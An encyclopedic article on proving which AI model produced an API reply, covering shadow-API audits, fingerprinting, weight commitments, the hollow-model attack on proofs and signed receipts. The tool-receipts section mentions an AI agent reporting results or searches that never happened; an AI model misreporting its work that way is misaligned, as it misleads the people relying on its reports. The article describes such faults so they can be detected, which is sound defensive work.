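# Cryptographic verification of which AI model produced an output

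## What has to be proved, and why reading the text is not enough

Cryptographic verification of model outputs is a family of methods for showing that a particular AI model produced a particular piece of text. These methods are needed because most people use large language models remotely. A customer's program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and a company's servers run the model and send text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that the servers use to compute its output, are stored on the company's machines and are often a trade secret. The reply usually includes a field naming a model, but whoever runs the server fills in that field and can put any name there.

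### From request to reply

Several companies can stand between the model and the person reading its answer. A developer trains the model. A host runs it, and may be the developer or a cloud company that rents out chips. A router forwards requests to one host or another, and an application builder sells the finished product to the public. Together they form the supplier chain. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists practical reasons for using routers: managing access keys, cutting costs, having a fallback and hiding the differences between providers behind one address.

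A customer's request contains a model name, messages, instructions, a list of tools the model may use and a few settings. If the request passes through a router, the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. The prompt and the reply are therefore readable text inside the router, and its operator can read or change either.

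The host's software wraps the messages in a template and may add instructions that the customer never sees. It then splits everything into tokens, or word pieces, and runs the model, a step called inference. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and a sampling rule picks one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until a stopping rule ends it. The host turns the tokens back into text and sends it down the chain, often in small chunks as it is generated.

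### The claim

What a provider has to prove is that this model version, on this input, gave this output.

"Model version" means one exact set of weights together with its number format, prompt template and rule for choosing tokens, which is much narrower than a product name. The input includes the hidden instructions as well as what the customer typed. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proof system proposed by Song (2026), the provider claims to hold a record of a computation that produces the visible response to the request and fits a configuration the provider has already published in sealed form. That configuration covers the weights, number formats, converter from text to tokens, templates, hidden insertions, sampling rule with the secret key behind its random choices, and stopping rules.

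Even this version tolerates some faults. Song's system accepts a response if the share of faulty computation and the share of wrongly chosen tokens are both below public thresholds, each set to one half by default. A provider could swap just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song defends the default by arguing that realistic cheats are cruder (sending a request to a cheaper model makes the whole computation faulty), and stricter thresholds require more computation to prove. A buyer should ask what the thresholds are before relying on the word "proved".

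The proof establishes only which model produced an output. It would be equally valid if the output were false, for example if the model had invented a court case. It also does not show that the model is safe, though it does help people who test for safety. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that an outside evaluator currently cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider now serves. With a proof of identity, the evaluator's results would apply to the live service, though the proof would not make those results more reliable.

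Changes made to a reply after the model produces it are a separate problem. If a router changes one word on the way to the customer, the host's proof remains valid, but for a text the customer never received. The customer can detect the change only by checking the proof against the text that arrived. Protecting the text in transit, however, does not prove which model produced it. In *AEX*, a design for signed API replies, a trusted party signs the link between a request and an output. Guan (2026) states that this does not establish which weights ran or whether a hidden prompt was present.

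### How the claim can be false

Most ways of making the claim false save somebody money. Song's catalogue begins with running a smaller or older model under the advertised name, perhaps only at busy hours. Next comes quantisation, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. This is cheaper and can change the output. A host can also skip some of the model's layers, swap the hidden prompt, or lower the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. It can cut the context, for example by dropping the early turns of a long conversation, which the customer may notice only as forgetfulness. It can return a cached answer to an earlier, similar request without running any model. A subtler method is to skip the check in speculative decoding, a standard speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

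Routers that relay a model's output may also tamper with it for reasons other than saving money. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites work that found malicious routers altering the commands a model issues to software tools, or stealing secrets from the traffic. For a programmer whose assistant executes those commands automatically, this is much worse than getting output from a cheaper model.

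Some deviations are innocent. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a router may convert formats, reuse stored responses or switch to a backup model that the customer has agreed to. Cryptography cannot determine whether a deviation breaks a contract, because that depends on what the seller promised.

### An audit of shadow APIs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such failures where one would expect them, among what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on their own credentials, get around the developers' regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send the requests. To find them, the team examined 2,113 papers with public code accepted at two major 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of these projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92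 used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the same web addresses, collected any new ones, and repeated the search until it found no more. It identified 17 services, whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three of the services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one service). They ran the same benchmarks on the official APIs for comparison. They also used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends carefully chosen prompts, turns the replies into a point in an abstract space, and guesses the known model whose point is nearest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest model was not the advertised one. At another three (12.50%), the nearest model was the advertised one,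 but the distance was suspiciously large.

Accuracy fell most on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three shadow services, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points.

All three of those endpoints passed the fingerprint check, so the biggest gap in the audit comes from services that were apparently running the right model. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the sellers had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the weights were right but the configuration was wrong, which is why the claim has to cover the whole model version.

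The 45.83% figure also calls for caution. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, though a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply a larger model than advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only nine billion parameters, yet scored just 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small is unlikely to score so well, so the fingerprint probably detected a real discrepancy but misidentified the model. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and do not extend their figures to the 14 services they did not test.

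### Why guessing from the text falls short

Fingerprinting is one of two broad approaches to this guesswork. The other is to test statistically whether two sets of replies come from the same source. Model Equality Testing, which Zhang and colleagues also used, measures the difference between replies from the suspect endpoint and replies from the official one, then estimates how likely a difference that large would be if the same model had written both. It needs no list of candidate models, but it cannot identify the substitute.

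Zhang and colleagues measured how often these tools err by setting up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing had a similar false alarm rate (4.67%) but missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

Those are respectable numbers, but they don't make an accusation reliable. Suppose one endpoint in ten cheats, and someone runs LLMmap on 1,000 endpoints. It would catch 95 of the 100 that cheat and wrongly flag 27 of the 900 honest ones, so the probability that a flagged endpoint is actually cheating would be 95/122, or about 78%. That is enough to justify looking further, but it is weak evidence for a lawsuit. The probability also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows.

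Substitution is harder to detect when a router swaps only some of the replies. In November 2026 Wu and colleagues published a study of 20 routers selling access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 factual and reasoning questions that it answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official API's. Seven of the ten cut-price routers differed from the official service on at least one model, against two of the ten that charged the same or more. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. In simulations where a quarter of the "Astra" answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test flagged the router only 4% of the time. The rate rose to 77.7% when half the answers were swapped, and reached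 100% only when all of them were. Swaps to an unrelated weak model were much easier to detect.

Results can also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 router-model pairs gained or lost a flag. They could not tell whether the routers had changed or the difference was measurement noise.

Any difference that is found has many possible causes. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three routers reported about 4,400. A long hidden prompt would explain the gap, but so would inflated token counts, and one of the three routers did charge for the extra tokens. In an early pilot, removing a single instruction about refusals coincided with a rise in Claude Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 out of 40, although the model was supposedly the same throughout.

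Better tests will narrow these error rates. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a tool that estimates what fraction of an endpoint's traffic goes to a substitute and adjusts the number of queries as it runs. But all of these tools measure an endpoint's behaviour on test questions, whereas a customer in a dispute cares about one reply, such as one that a doctor acted on last Tuesday. Even a customer who knows that a router sends exactly a quarter of its traffic to a substitute can say only that this reply had a 75% chance of being genuine. A seller who recognises the test questions can also use the genuine model for those and a substitute for the rest.

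### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Evidence about one reply has to be tied to that reply, and cryptographers have had the tools for this for decades.

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the one AEX uses, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Capitalizing a single letter changes the whole hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing two hashes is as good as comparing the data, whether the data are a one-line reply or hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

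A digital signature shows who vouched for something. In a toy version of RSA, an older signature scheme, a provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a reply whose hash is 4, it raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then raise 16 to the 3rd power, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which matches the reply's hash. If a router alters the reply so that its hash becomes 5, the match fails. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the secret 7. AEX uses a different scheme called Ed25519, but it also signs with a private key and checks the signature with a public key.

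The signature does not prove that the signer's claim is true. A host that ran a cheaper model can just as easily sign a statement naming the expensive one, and the signature will still verify.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes a choice while keeping it hidden. Suppose a provider wants to fix today which of two models, A or B, it will serve tomorrow, without telling its rivals. Publishing the hash of the letter "A" would reveal the choice, since anyone could hash both letters and compare. So the provider picks a long random number, hashes it together with the letter, and publishes only the hash. Tomorrow it reveals the number and the letter, and anyone can redo the hash to check them. The random number hides the choice until then. The provider also can't switch to "B", because it would need another random number that gives the same hash with "B", and finding one is infeasible.

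A provider can make a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, and it may never want to reveal them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a model once and then proves, for each response, that the committed model produced it. The commitment only fixes which model the provider means. The provider still has to prove that this model produced the response, which takes much more computation.

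## Fixing which model version is meant

A provider that wants to commit to a model version must first specify what that version consists of. A product name is not enough, because the provider can retrain the model, compress it or rewrite its hidden instructions without changing the name. Many APIs also accept an alias such as "latest", which the provider points at whichever version it currently prefers, so the same request can reach different weights on different days.

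*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) mentions scholars' concerns that OpenAI's models had got worse over time. Such complaints are hard to settle when a model's name doesn't identify a specific version, because the two sides may be arguing about different models. A dated name (the product name plus a release date) helps, but the provider still controls the label, and the label may not cover the hidden prompt or the number format the model runs in.

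An alias such as "latest" does little harm if the provider publishes a signed and dated statement of which version it points to. For example, the provider could state that from nine o'clock on 3 March, "latest" means the version whose full description has a certain hash.

### The version manifest

A manifest is a file listing every part of the model version that can affect the output. Its hash can serve as the version's exact name. Song's sealed configuration is such a list, with fourteen entries ranging from the weights to the stopping rules. If the manifest omits a part, the provider can change that part and every listed entry will still pass verification.

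The entry for weights has to cover every file the server loads. Developers often adjust a model with an adapter, a small extra file of weights that modifies the main ones. If the manifest lists only the main files, a provider can add an adapter and change the model's behaviour without changing any listed hash.

Changing a model's number format can change its output. In *Sable*, a proof system for open-weight models, Solberg (2026) converted the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B to whole-number arithmetic and compared it with the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text. Given the same preceding text, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Even this careful, openly disclosed conversion changed about one choice in seven, and in a generated reply one different token can change everything after it. If a manifest names only the 16-bit files, the provider can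 make a much cruder conversion. Solberg also requires a separate hash for the rounding constants and lookup tables, since a server that can choose them can change the computation without changing the weights.

A tokenizer is the program that converts text to token numbers and back. A provider that can choose the tokenizer can feed the model different numbers for the same words, or convert the model's output numbers into different words. Solberg has customers run the tokenizer themselves. Song adds a rule that the software must convert instructions, customer text and tool results separately, so that nothing a customer types can become the special marker that opens an instruction.

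If the manifest leaves out the template or the hidden prompt, a provider can instruct the same weights to answer briefly, avoid a subject or recommend an advertiser's product. Under Solberg's solution, the customer must receive the whole token sequence, including the hidden prompt, and rejects a proof about any other sequence. Providers that regard their prompts as trade secrets are unlikely to accept that. With Song's sealed configuration, a customer can check that the hidden prompt has not changed but cannot read it. If the prompt contains today's date, the manifest should hold the rule that inserts the date, or the provider will need a new version every day.

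The sampling rule includes the source of its random numbers. If the manifest fixes everything except the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, the provider can run the model twenty times and send the shortest answer, which will still be a genuine output of the right model. Solberg prevents this by computing the seed as a hash of a random number from the customer, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. The provider can still refuse requests until a customer's number produces a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. In Song's system the provider also contributes a random number, and Song concedes that nothing stops the provider from trying several.

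A stopping rule lists the tokens that end a reply and sets a maximum length. Without one, the first half of a valid reply is also a valid reply, and the provider can save money by cutting answers short. According to Solberg, FlashProve, the proof system Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a truncated reply as a complete one.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware, so some systems accept small numerical errors. For those systems, the manifest also has to fix how much error the verifier will accept. Otherwise a provider could widen the tolerance later.

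### Public and hiding commitments

If anyone can download the weights, the commitment can be the public root of a Merkle tree. The provider cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Anyone with the same files can compute the same root, so they do not have to trust the provider about which weights it represents. Solberg's root covers the integer model, so an outsider first has to run the published conversion program, which always gives the same result.

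Commitments also differ in which copy of the weights they cover. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme, the provider commits to the full-precision model it claims to run. This suits a customer who paid for full precision, since any compression counts as a deviation. Song's commitment covers the weights as the server stores them, which suits a provider that openly sells a compressed version.

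Secret weights need more protection than a plain root gives. A rival could test a guess against the root, as with the bare hash of the letter "A", and might confirm that a supposedly proprietary model is an open one under a new name. The more serious leak comes from the proofs. Solberg's system, like many others, expands the weights into a longer, redundant list of numbers, commits to that list, and reveals a few random positions from it in every proof.

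Repeated Sable proofs would eventually reveal a closed model's weights. For example, two secret weights, 5 and 3, can be encoded with the formula 5 + 3*x*, which gives 8, 11, 14 and 17 for *x* from 1 to 4. Any two of these values are enough to work out both weights, but one is not. Sable encodes a column of about 8.4 million weights as a list twice as long, and each proof reveals 612 entries. Half the list is enough to solve for the weights, and Solberg calculates that a customer would have that much after about 19,000 proofs.

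A hiding commitment mixes random numbers into the list first. In the toy example the formula becomes 5 + 3*x* + *rx*², where *r* is random and secret. A customer who sees the value at *x* = 1 learns nothing about the weights, because any pair of weights would give that value for some *r*. A second value reveals some information, and a third reveals both weights. Mixing in more random numbers makes more openings safe, but the provider fixes their number when it makes the commitment, which limits how many proofs the commitment can support. Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches of requests. A provider that reaches its limit has to publish a new commitment, and its customers then need a reason to believe that the new one contains the same weights.

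Song gets around the limit by checking the revealed positions inside the zero-knowledge proof, where the customer never sees them. But the argument that nothing leaks is still incomplete for the newest version of the prover.

Solberg's security argument assumes that every committed weight lies within a certain range. Anyone can confirm this for open weights by recomputing the root, but a provider that hides its weights would also have to prove that they are in range, once for each release.

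### Tying the commitment to a name

To a customer, a commitment is just a string of characters, so someone has to vouch that it represents the advertised product. Solberg's rule is that the server being checked must never be the one to vouch for it. A registry publishes the commitment when the developer releases the model, and customers look it up. If the weights are open, customers need to place little trust in the registry, because anyone can recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, customers have to rely on the developer's signature or on an auditor who has seen the weights.

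Developers already have a standard way to sign model files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing library that handles models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard in June. The signer can use a key from a certificate authority, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to an online identity. A self-signed certificate shows that the same key signed two releases, but not whose key it is. With Sigstore, the person checking the files states which identity should have signed them, and the software tests the signature against that identity (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

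Adoption has come mainly from sites that distribute models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, lists Google's Kaggle as another adopter. An industry group's guide to signing, Coalition for Secure AI (2026), sets out maturity levels for organisations and still lists further standardisation as future work.

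Google (2025) describes the purpose of signing as letting users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. This check requires hashing the model files, so a host that downloads the model can confirm that it received the developer's version, but a customer who uses the model through an API cannot. Signing therefore protects only the step from developer to host. To protect the customer as well, the developer could sign the manifest and the weight commitment, and the host could then prove that its outputs came from the committed weights.

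The same commitment can connect a product to its test results. In South and colleagues' method, a provider runs a benchmark, proves each answer, and publishes the results with a hash of the weights. If a customer later doubts an output, the provider must prove that weights with the same hash can produce it. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including a GPT-2-style language model. For a commercial chatbot, the published hash should cover the whole manifest, since a provider could keep the tested weights and change the hidden prompt.

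*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a protocol for certifying evaluations, has the provider commit to its model before seeing the auditor's challenge questions. Otherwise, the provider could train a model on the questions and then commit to that model.

### The hollow LLM

Without such a tie, even a valid proof can mislead. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) studies systems in which the provider publishes a model's architecture (the number and size of its layers) but keeps the weights secret behind a commitment. A valid proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and, in that architecture, produces this output from this input. But the provider chose those weights, and the proof doesn't rule out weights that make most of the architecture useless.

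Suppose a provider has a six-layer model and wants to sell it as a twelve-layer one. In the usual design for language models, each layer computes a correction and adds it to its input. If every weight in the correction is zero, the layer passes its input through unchanged. So the provider adds six layers of zeros, commits to all twelve, and runs only the original six when a customer sends a query. When an auditor asks for a proof, the provider fills in the added layers' results, which it knows without computing anything, and the proof is valid. Gong and colleagues also show how to fake width. The declared model carries several identical copies of each internal number and merges them at the end.

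One experiment used both tricks to present a small model with six layers and a width of 512 as one with twelve layers and a width of 1,024. The resulting hollow model answered as fast as the original small model. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. Proving took nearly the same resources for the hollow model as for the honest large one, so the resources used for a proof can't be used to detect the substitution.

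How much this matters in practice is debatable. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper said providers have only a weak motive to inflate a model's size. Many customers judge a model by its answers, and a hollow model's answers are only as good as the small model's. Customers might therefore notice a large exaggeration, while a modest one might save the provider little. Gong and colleagues reply that modest savings add up across a large service. But a provider could also exploit the weakness without hollow layers, by committing to an older or less thoroughly trained model of the same shape, and its proofs would be just as valid.

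Gong and colleagues discuss several remedies but find none complete. The provider could also prove that its weight matrices are not mostly zeros. They report no measurements of the overhead but expect it to be substantial if every matrix is checked, and an attacker could still design nonzero weights that do no useful work. Auditors could send difficult prompts or have parts of the model switched off to see whether the answers change, which makes cheating riskier but does not rule it out. Trusted hardware could confirm that the server ran all the declared layers. The provider would then save no computation, but the model would still be the small one padded with zeros.

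The attack does not apply to public weights, or to a commitment that someone has tied to a known reference model; Gong and colleagues exclude both cases from their study. For secret weights, who vouches for the commitment therefore matters more than extra proofs about its contents. A developer's signature takes little computation and stops a separate host from substituting a hollow model, but it does not stop a developer from hollowing out its own. An auditor with access to the weights would notice six layers of zeros, but the developer has to grant that access.

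## Signed receipts from the provider

Once a model version has an exact name, the provider can create a receipt by attaching that name to each reply and signing the two together. In the simplest form, sketched by the blogger meawoppl (2026), the provider hashes the request and the reply, adds the model's name and the time, and signs the record with a key that customers can look up under the provider's web domain. It is harder to ensure that the customer's software and the provider's hash exactly the same data, because replies often arrive in pieces and companies along the way may rewrite them. Guan designed AEX to deal with these problems.

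### Making and checking a receipt

A customer's program asks for an AEX receipt by adding an "attestation" field to its request. The field can contain a nonce, which is a random number used once, and a flag that makes the receipt required.

Requests and replies travel as JSON, a text format for structured data. Two programs can write the same data differently, by reordering the fields, adding spaces or writing 1 as 1.0, and each difference changes the hash. Under AEX, both sides therefore convert the data to canonical JSON, a standard form with only one way to write any given content, before hashing it.

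The provider then computes a request commitment, a SHA-256 hash of the request and the nonce. Some gateways add harmless fields, such as a tracking number, so the customer chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last option also records which of the chosen fields were absent. If a customer lists "tools" but sends none, and a gateway adds one, the hash will not match.

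The nonce lets the customer recognise an old receipt that someone is passing off as new. It doesn't keep a short, predictable request private, because the provider copies the nonce into the receipt. Anyone who sees the receipt can hash likely requests with that nonce until one matches the hash in the receipt.

The output commitment comes next and is a hash of the complete reply, including the field that names the model. The provider signs both commitments, the nonce and its own name with an Ed25519 key. To check the receipt, the customer's program recomputes both hashes from its own copies of the request and reply, fetches the public key from a fixed address on the signer's website, and verifies the signature. The request hashes will differ if a router changed the question, and the output hashes will differ if it changed the answer.

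All this takes very little time. Guan ran five scenarios 20 times each on a prototype, and all 100 receipts passed. In the simplest scenario, the whole exchange took a median of 2.3 milliseconds, including 0.5 for checking. The slowest type of check took 1.5 milliseconds. For comparison, a real model often needs seconds to answer. The prototype ran on one computer with a simulator in place of a model, so these figures don't show how a busy service would perform. Guan doesn't report receipt sizes, but judging by the format, a basic receipt should take up about half a kilobyte, roughly half of it hashes and signature.

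### Replies that arrive in chunks

When a provider streams a reply, it sends the first words before it has generated the last. It can't sign the complete text at the start, and separate signatures on each chunk would not reveal a missing one. AEX links the chunks in a hash chain instead:

H*ᵢ* = SHA-256(label ‖ *i* ‖ C*ᵢ*)

chain₀ = SHA-256(label ‖ *r* ‖ *e*)

chain*ᵢ* = SHA-256(chain*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ H*ᵢ*)

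Here *Cᵢ* is the *i*th chunk in canonical form, and ‖ means joining data end to end. The request commitment is *r*, and *e* is the commitment to the request as the model received it, which equals *r* if nobody rewrote the request. Each label is a fixed string that prevents a hash made for one purpose from being used for another. The provider signs the last value in the chain.

Suppose the reply is "Do not drive", in three chunks of one word each. This example replaces SHA-256 with simple arithmetic so that the chain can be followed by hand. H*ᵢ* is a two-digit number whose first digit is the chunk's position and whose second is its number of letters. Each new chain value is the previous one multiplied by 3, plus H*ᵢ*, keeping only the last two digits. The starting value, which comes from the request, is 41.

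| Chunk | H*ᵢ* | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| Do | 12 | 3 × 41 + 12 = 135, keep 35 |
| not | 23 | 3 × 35 + 23 = 128, keep 28 |
| drive | 35 | 3 × 28 + 35 = 119, keep 19 |

The provider signs 19. If a router deletes "not", "drive" moves to second place and the customer's program gets 30. Swapping the last two words gives 23, and cutting the reply off after "not" gives 28. A different question, with a starting value of 42, would give 46. The toy version is easy to defeat, because replacing "not" with "now", which has the same number of letters, leaves the result at 19. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute for SHA-256.

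The signature arrives with the final chunk, so a reply that breaks off has no signature. The provider can therefore send signed checkpoints along the way. If the reply breaks off after a checkpoint, the customer knows that the text up to that point is genuine and that the rest is missing, but can't tell whether the connection failed or somebody cut it.

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) describes a rival format in which the provider signs twice. The first signature, made before the reply begins, covers the model's name and the request. The second, made at the end, covers the text. The customer's program can then reject the wrong model before it shows any text. It must also reject any text that arrives after the final signature, because otherwise an attacker could add a sentence to a reply that the program has already marked as verified.

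The formats also differ in what they protect. Flores gives two sample rules for extracting the text to sign, and both leave out the commands a model issues to software tools. Under either rule, a malicious router could alter a coding assistant's commands without invalidating the signature. AEX hashes each whole chunk, including any commands.

### Gateways that rewrite

Many companies run a gateway that changes prompts on purpose, for instance by adding "Answer in French". Under the plain scheme this would look like tampering, because the request the provider signed isn't the one the customer sent.

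AEX lets the gateway's operator disclose the change. The gateway signs a transform record containing its name, commitments to the request before and after the change, and a label for the rule it applied. The provider includes the record in the receipt. If several gateways changed the request, their records must form an unbroken chain from the customer's request to the one the model received. AEX handles changes to outputs similarly. The host signs its original output, and a gateway that changes it, for example by removing a phone number, signs a record linking the old output to the new one.

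These records show who changed something, but the hashes don't reveal what changed. A customer might learn only that a gateway applied a rule called "normalize-openai-chat/v1". But in a dispute between suppliers, the customer can ask the gateway's operator for the text behind the hash, and the operator can't produce a different text that matches. Guan does not claim that the records show whether a change was reasonable.

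### Route receipts

The model's name and the text leave out much of what happened to a request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" that describes the path a request took through the provider's systems. Four of its ten required fields hold the format version, two identifiers and the time. The other six record whether the model name was fixed or an alias whose target can change, whether a backup took over, whether a safety system intervened, what kind of region handled the request, whether the reply was complete, and which details the provider has withheld. The provider must give a reason, such as privacy or a trade secret, for each detail it withholds.

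Schmalbach illustrates the idea with a fictional legal software company whose product leaves an important exception out of a contract summary. The route receipt records no backup model and no lost input. It shows that the alias "contract-pro-latest" pointed to a version dated 18 April, while the company had tested the 2 March version, so the engineers can start by investigating the version change.

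That example relies on fields for the requested and actual model, which Schmalbach makes optional. The format also has no field for a signature, so by itself a route receipt is just another unsigned statement from the provider. AEX could provide the missing signature, because its output commitment would cover a route receipt placed inside the reply.

Schmalbach also read the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs, as it stood on 29 April 2026, to see how much of this information they already supply.

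| Platform | What customers or operators can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations, data location settings | The version behind an alias; a general record of fallbacks |
| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations, usage counts | The version behind an alias; the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier; the model its prompt router chose | A record of tool searches; the region for each request |
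| Google Vertex AI / Gemini | Stable and "latest" model names, reasoning budget, routing settings | A record of the route actually taken |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices of model changes; router settings | Any record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing and fallback settings; the fallback model used | A record of tool searches; a single combined receipt |
| vLLM | Settings and logs, for the operator | A portable record for each answer |
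| SGLang | Settings and performance data, for the operator | A portable record for each answer |

None of the eight gave customers a single portable record of each answer's whole route. The survey covers only documentation, so providers may well keep such records internally. If they do, route receipts would be easier to introduce, because much of the work would be gathering existing data in one place.

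### Receipts for tool calls

An AI agent that searches a mailbox may report five emails when the search found three, or describe a search it never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses this with receipts for the tools instead of the model. The software around the model runs each tool and signs a record of the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, and the time. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a valid receipt. A checking program then compares the model's claims with the receipts.

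Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with planted errors. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds to each reply. Basu acknowledges that real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones.

These receipts are useful to whoever runs the agent but weak as evidence for outsiders. Basu signs them with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to sign and check, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. Basu also writes that changing the recorded number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signing formula in the paper leaves that number out, so catching the change would require the tool's original output. A public-key signature over the whole record would fix both problems. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a draft standard, describes signed tool calls and receipts that link several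 agents, and reports that both were in production use by June.

### Who signs today

No major provider appears to sign its API replies. meawoppl found none in March 2026, and Flores knew of none in August. In November, Anthropic wrote that users still had no way to check which model had answered them.

Some smaller services do sign. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every reply from its EigenAI service carries a signature. On AntSeed, a network that connects buyers and sellers of AI services, sellers provide signatures on supported connections.

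There is some demand for signed receipts. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to prove to strangers that OpenAI's API had returned a particular text. OpenAI stores the reply under an ID, but only the customer's own project can retrieve it, and anybody can fake a screenshot. Another user answered that OpenAI runs thousands of servers in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and that a signing key on all of them would not stay secret for long. The first user suggested keeping the key in a separate, well-guarded signing service instead.

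meawoppl considers the engineering trivial and blames economics. A customer can resell or reuse a signed legal analysis, because others can check where it came from, while the provider gets paid only once. This is speculation, and so is another possible motive: a signed reply gives an unhappy customer evidence against the provider.

Flores's format and a competing one, the Crovia Seal, are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body that has not yet adopted either. Flores has working software for checking receipts, but it depends on a public register of providers' keys that nobody runs yet.

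### When the signer is the suspect

The main objection to receipts is that the provider under suspicion signs them, and it can put a valid signature on a receipt that names the wrong model. AntSeed concedes that signatures only "prove who served which bytes".

The objection is much weaker against a router, because the router doesn't hold the host's key. Flores considers a customer who asks for model X through a router that secretly calls the cheaper model Y. The router can't forge a receipt for X, and if it passes on the genuine receipt, the customer sees the name Y. It can drop the receipt, but a missing receipt exposes it if the host is known to sign everything. The check works only if the customer requires the host's signature and rejects the router's own. The name must also identify a specific version, since a router can still swap two versions that share a name.

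If the host itself is lying, Flores argues, it can deny an unsigned claim but not a signed one, which the deceived customer keeps. That is true, but somebody still has to show that the claim is false, and the receipt doesn't help with that. Without receipts, a seller confronted with the kind of statistical audit described earlier could reply that the auditor had edited the answers or that they came from someone else. With receipts, the audit compares the seller's signed claims with its signed outputs, which removes any doubt about whose outputs they are but doesn't make the statistics stronger.

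The usefulness of a false receipt to the customer also depends on who signed it. Most of the shadow APIs described earlier had anonymous operators, so a customer who proved that one had signed a false receipt would have nobody to sue. A large company with contracts and a reputation has far more to lose if it is caught.

The signed claim must also be specific, because a provider that signs only a product name can argue that the name covered several versions. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) includes an optional field for a hash of the weights, but a hash of the whole manifest would leave less to dispute.

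### How receipts fail in practice

The easiest attack is to remove the receipt, which a customer's program won't notice if it accepts unsigned replies. When AEX's "required" flag is set, the service must return an error if it can't supply a receipt, and the customer's program should treat a missing one as a failure. Flores has providers declare publicly, in the register and in their domain records, whether they sign every reply. If a provider has promised to, an unsigned reply in its name is invalid. Programs will probably have to accept unsigned replies for as long as most providers send them. For such programs, the software library *llm_sign* has a function that checks whether a signature is present and leaves the decision to the application, so it gives no protection if the developer ignores the result.

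A program can also trust the wrong signer. An attacker can sign a reply with its own key and point to its own website for the matching public key, and the signature will verify. The program will catch this only if it compares the signer with the provider it meant to contact. Flores therefore requires the program to take the provider's identity from its own settings, never from the receipt. In case the register is corrupt, the provider also publishes a hash of its keys under its own domain, so a forger would need to control both. *llm_sign* has an option for developers' own test servers that accepts whatever certificate comes with the reply. If developers left it on in a finished product, the product would accept replies signed by anyone.

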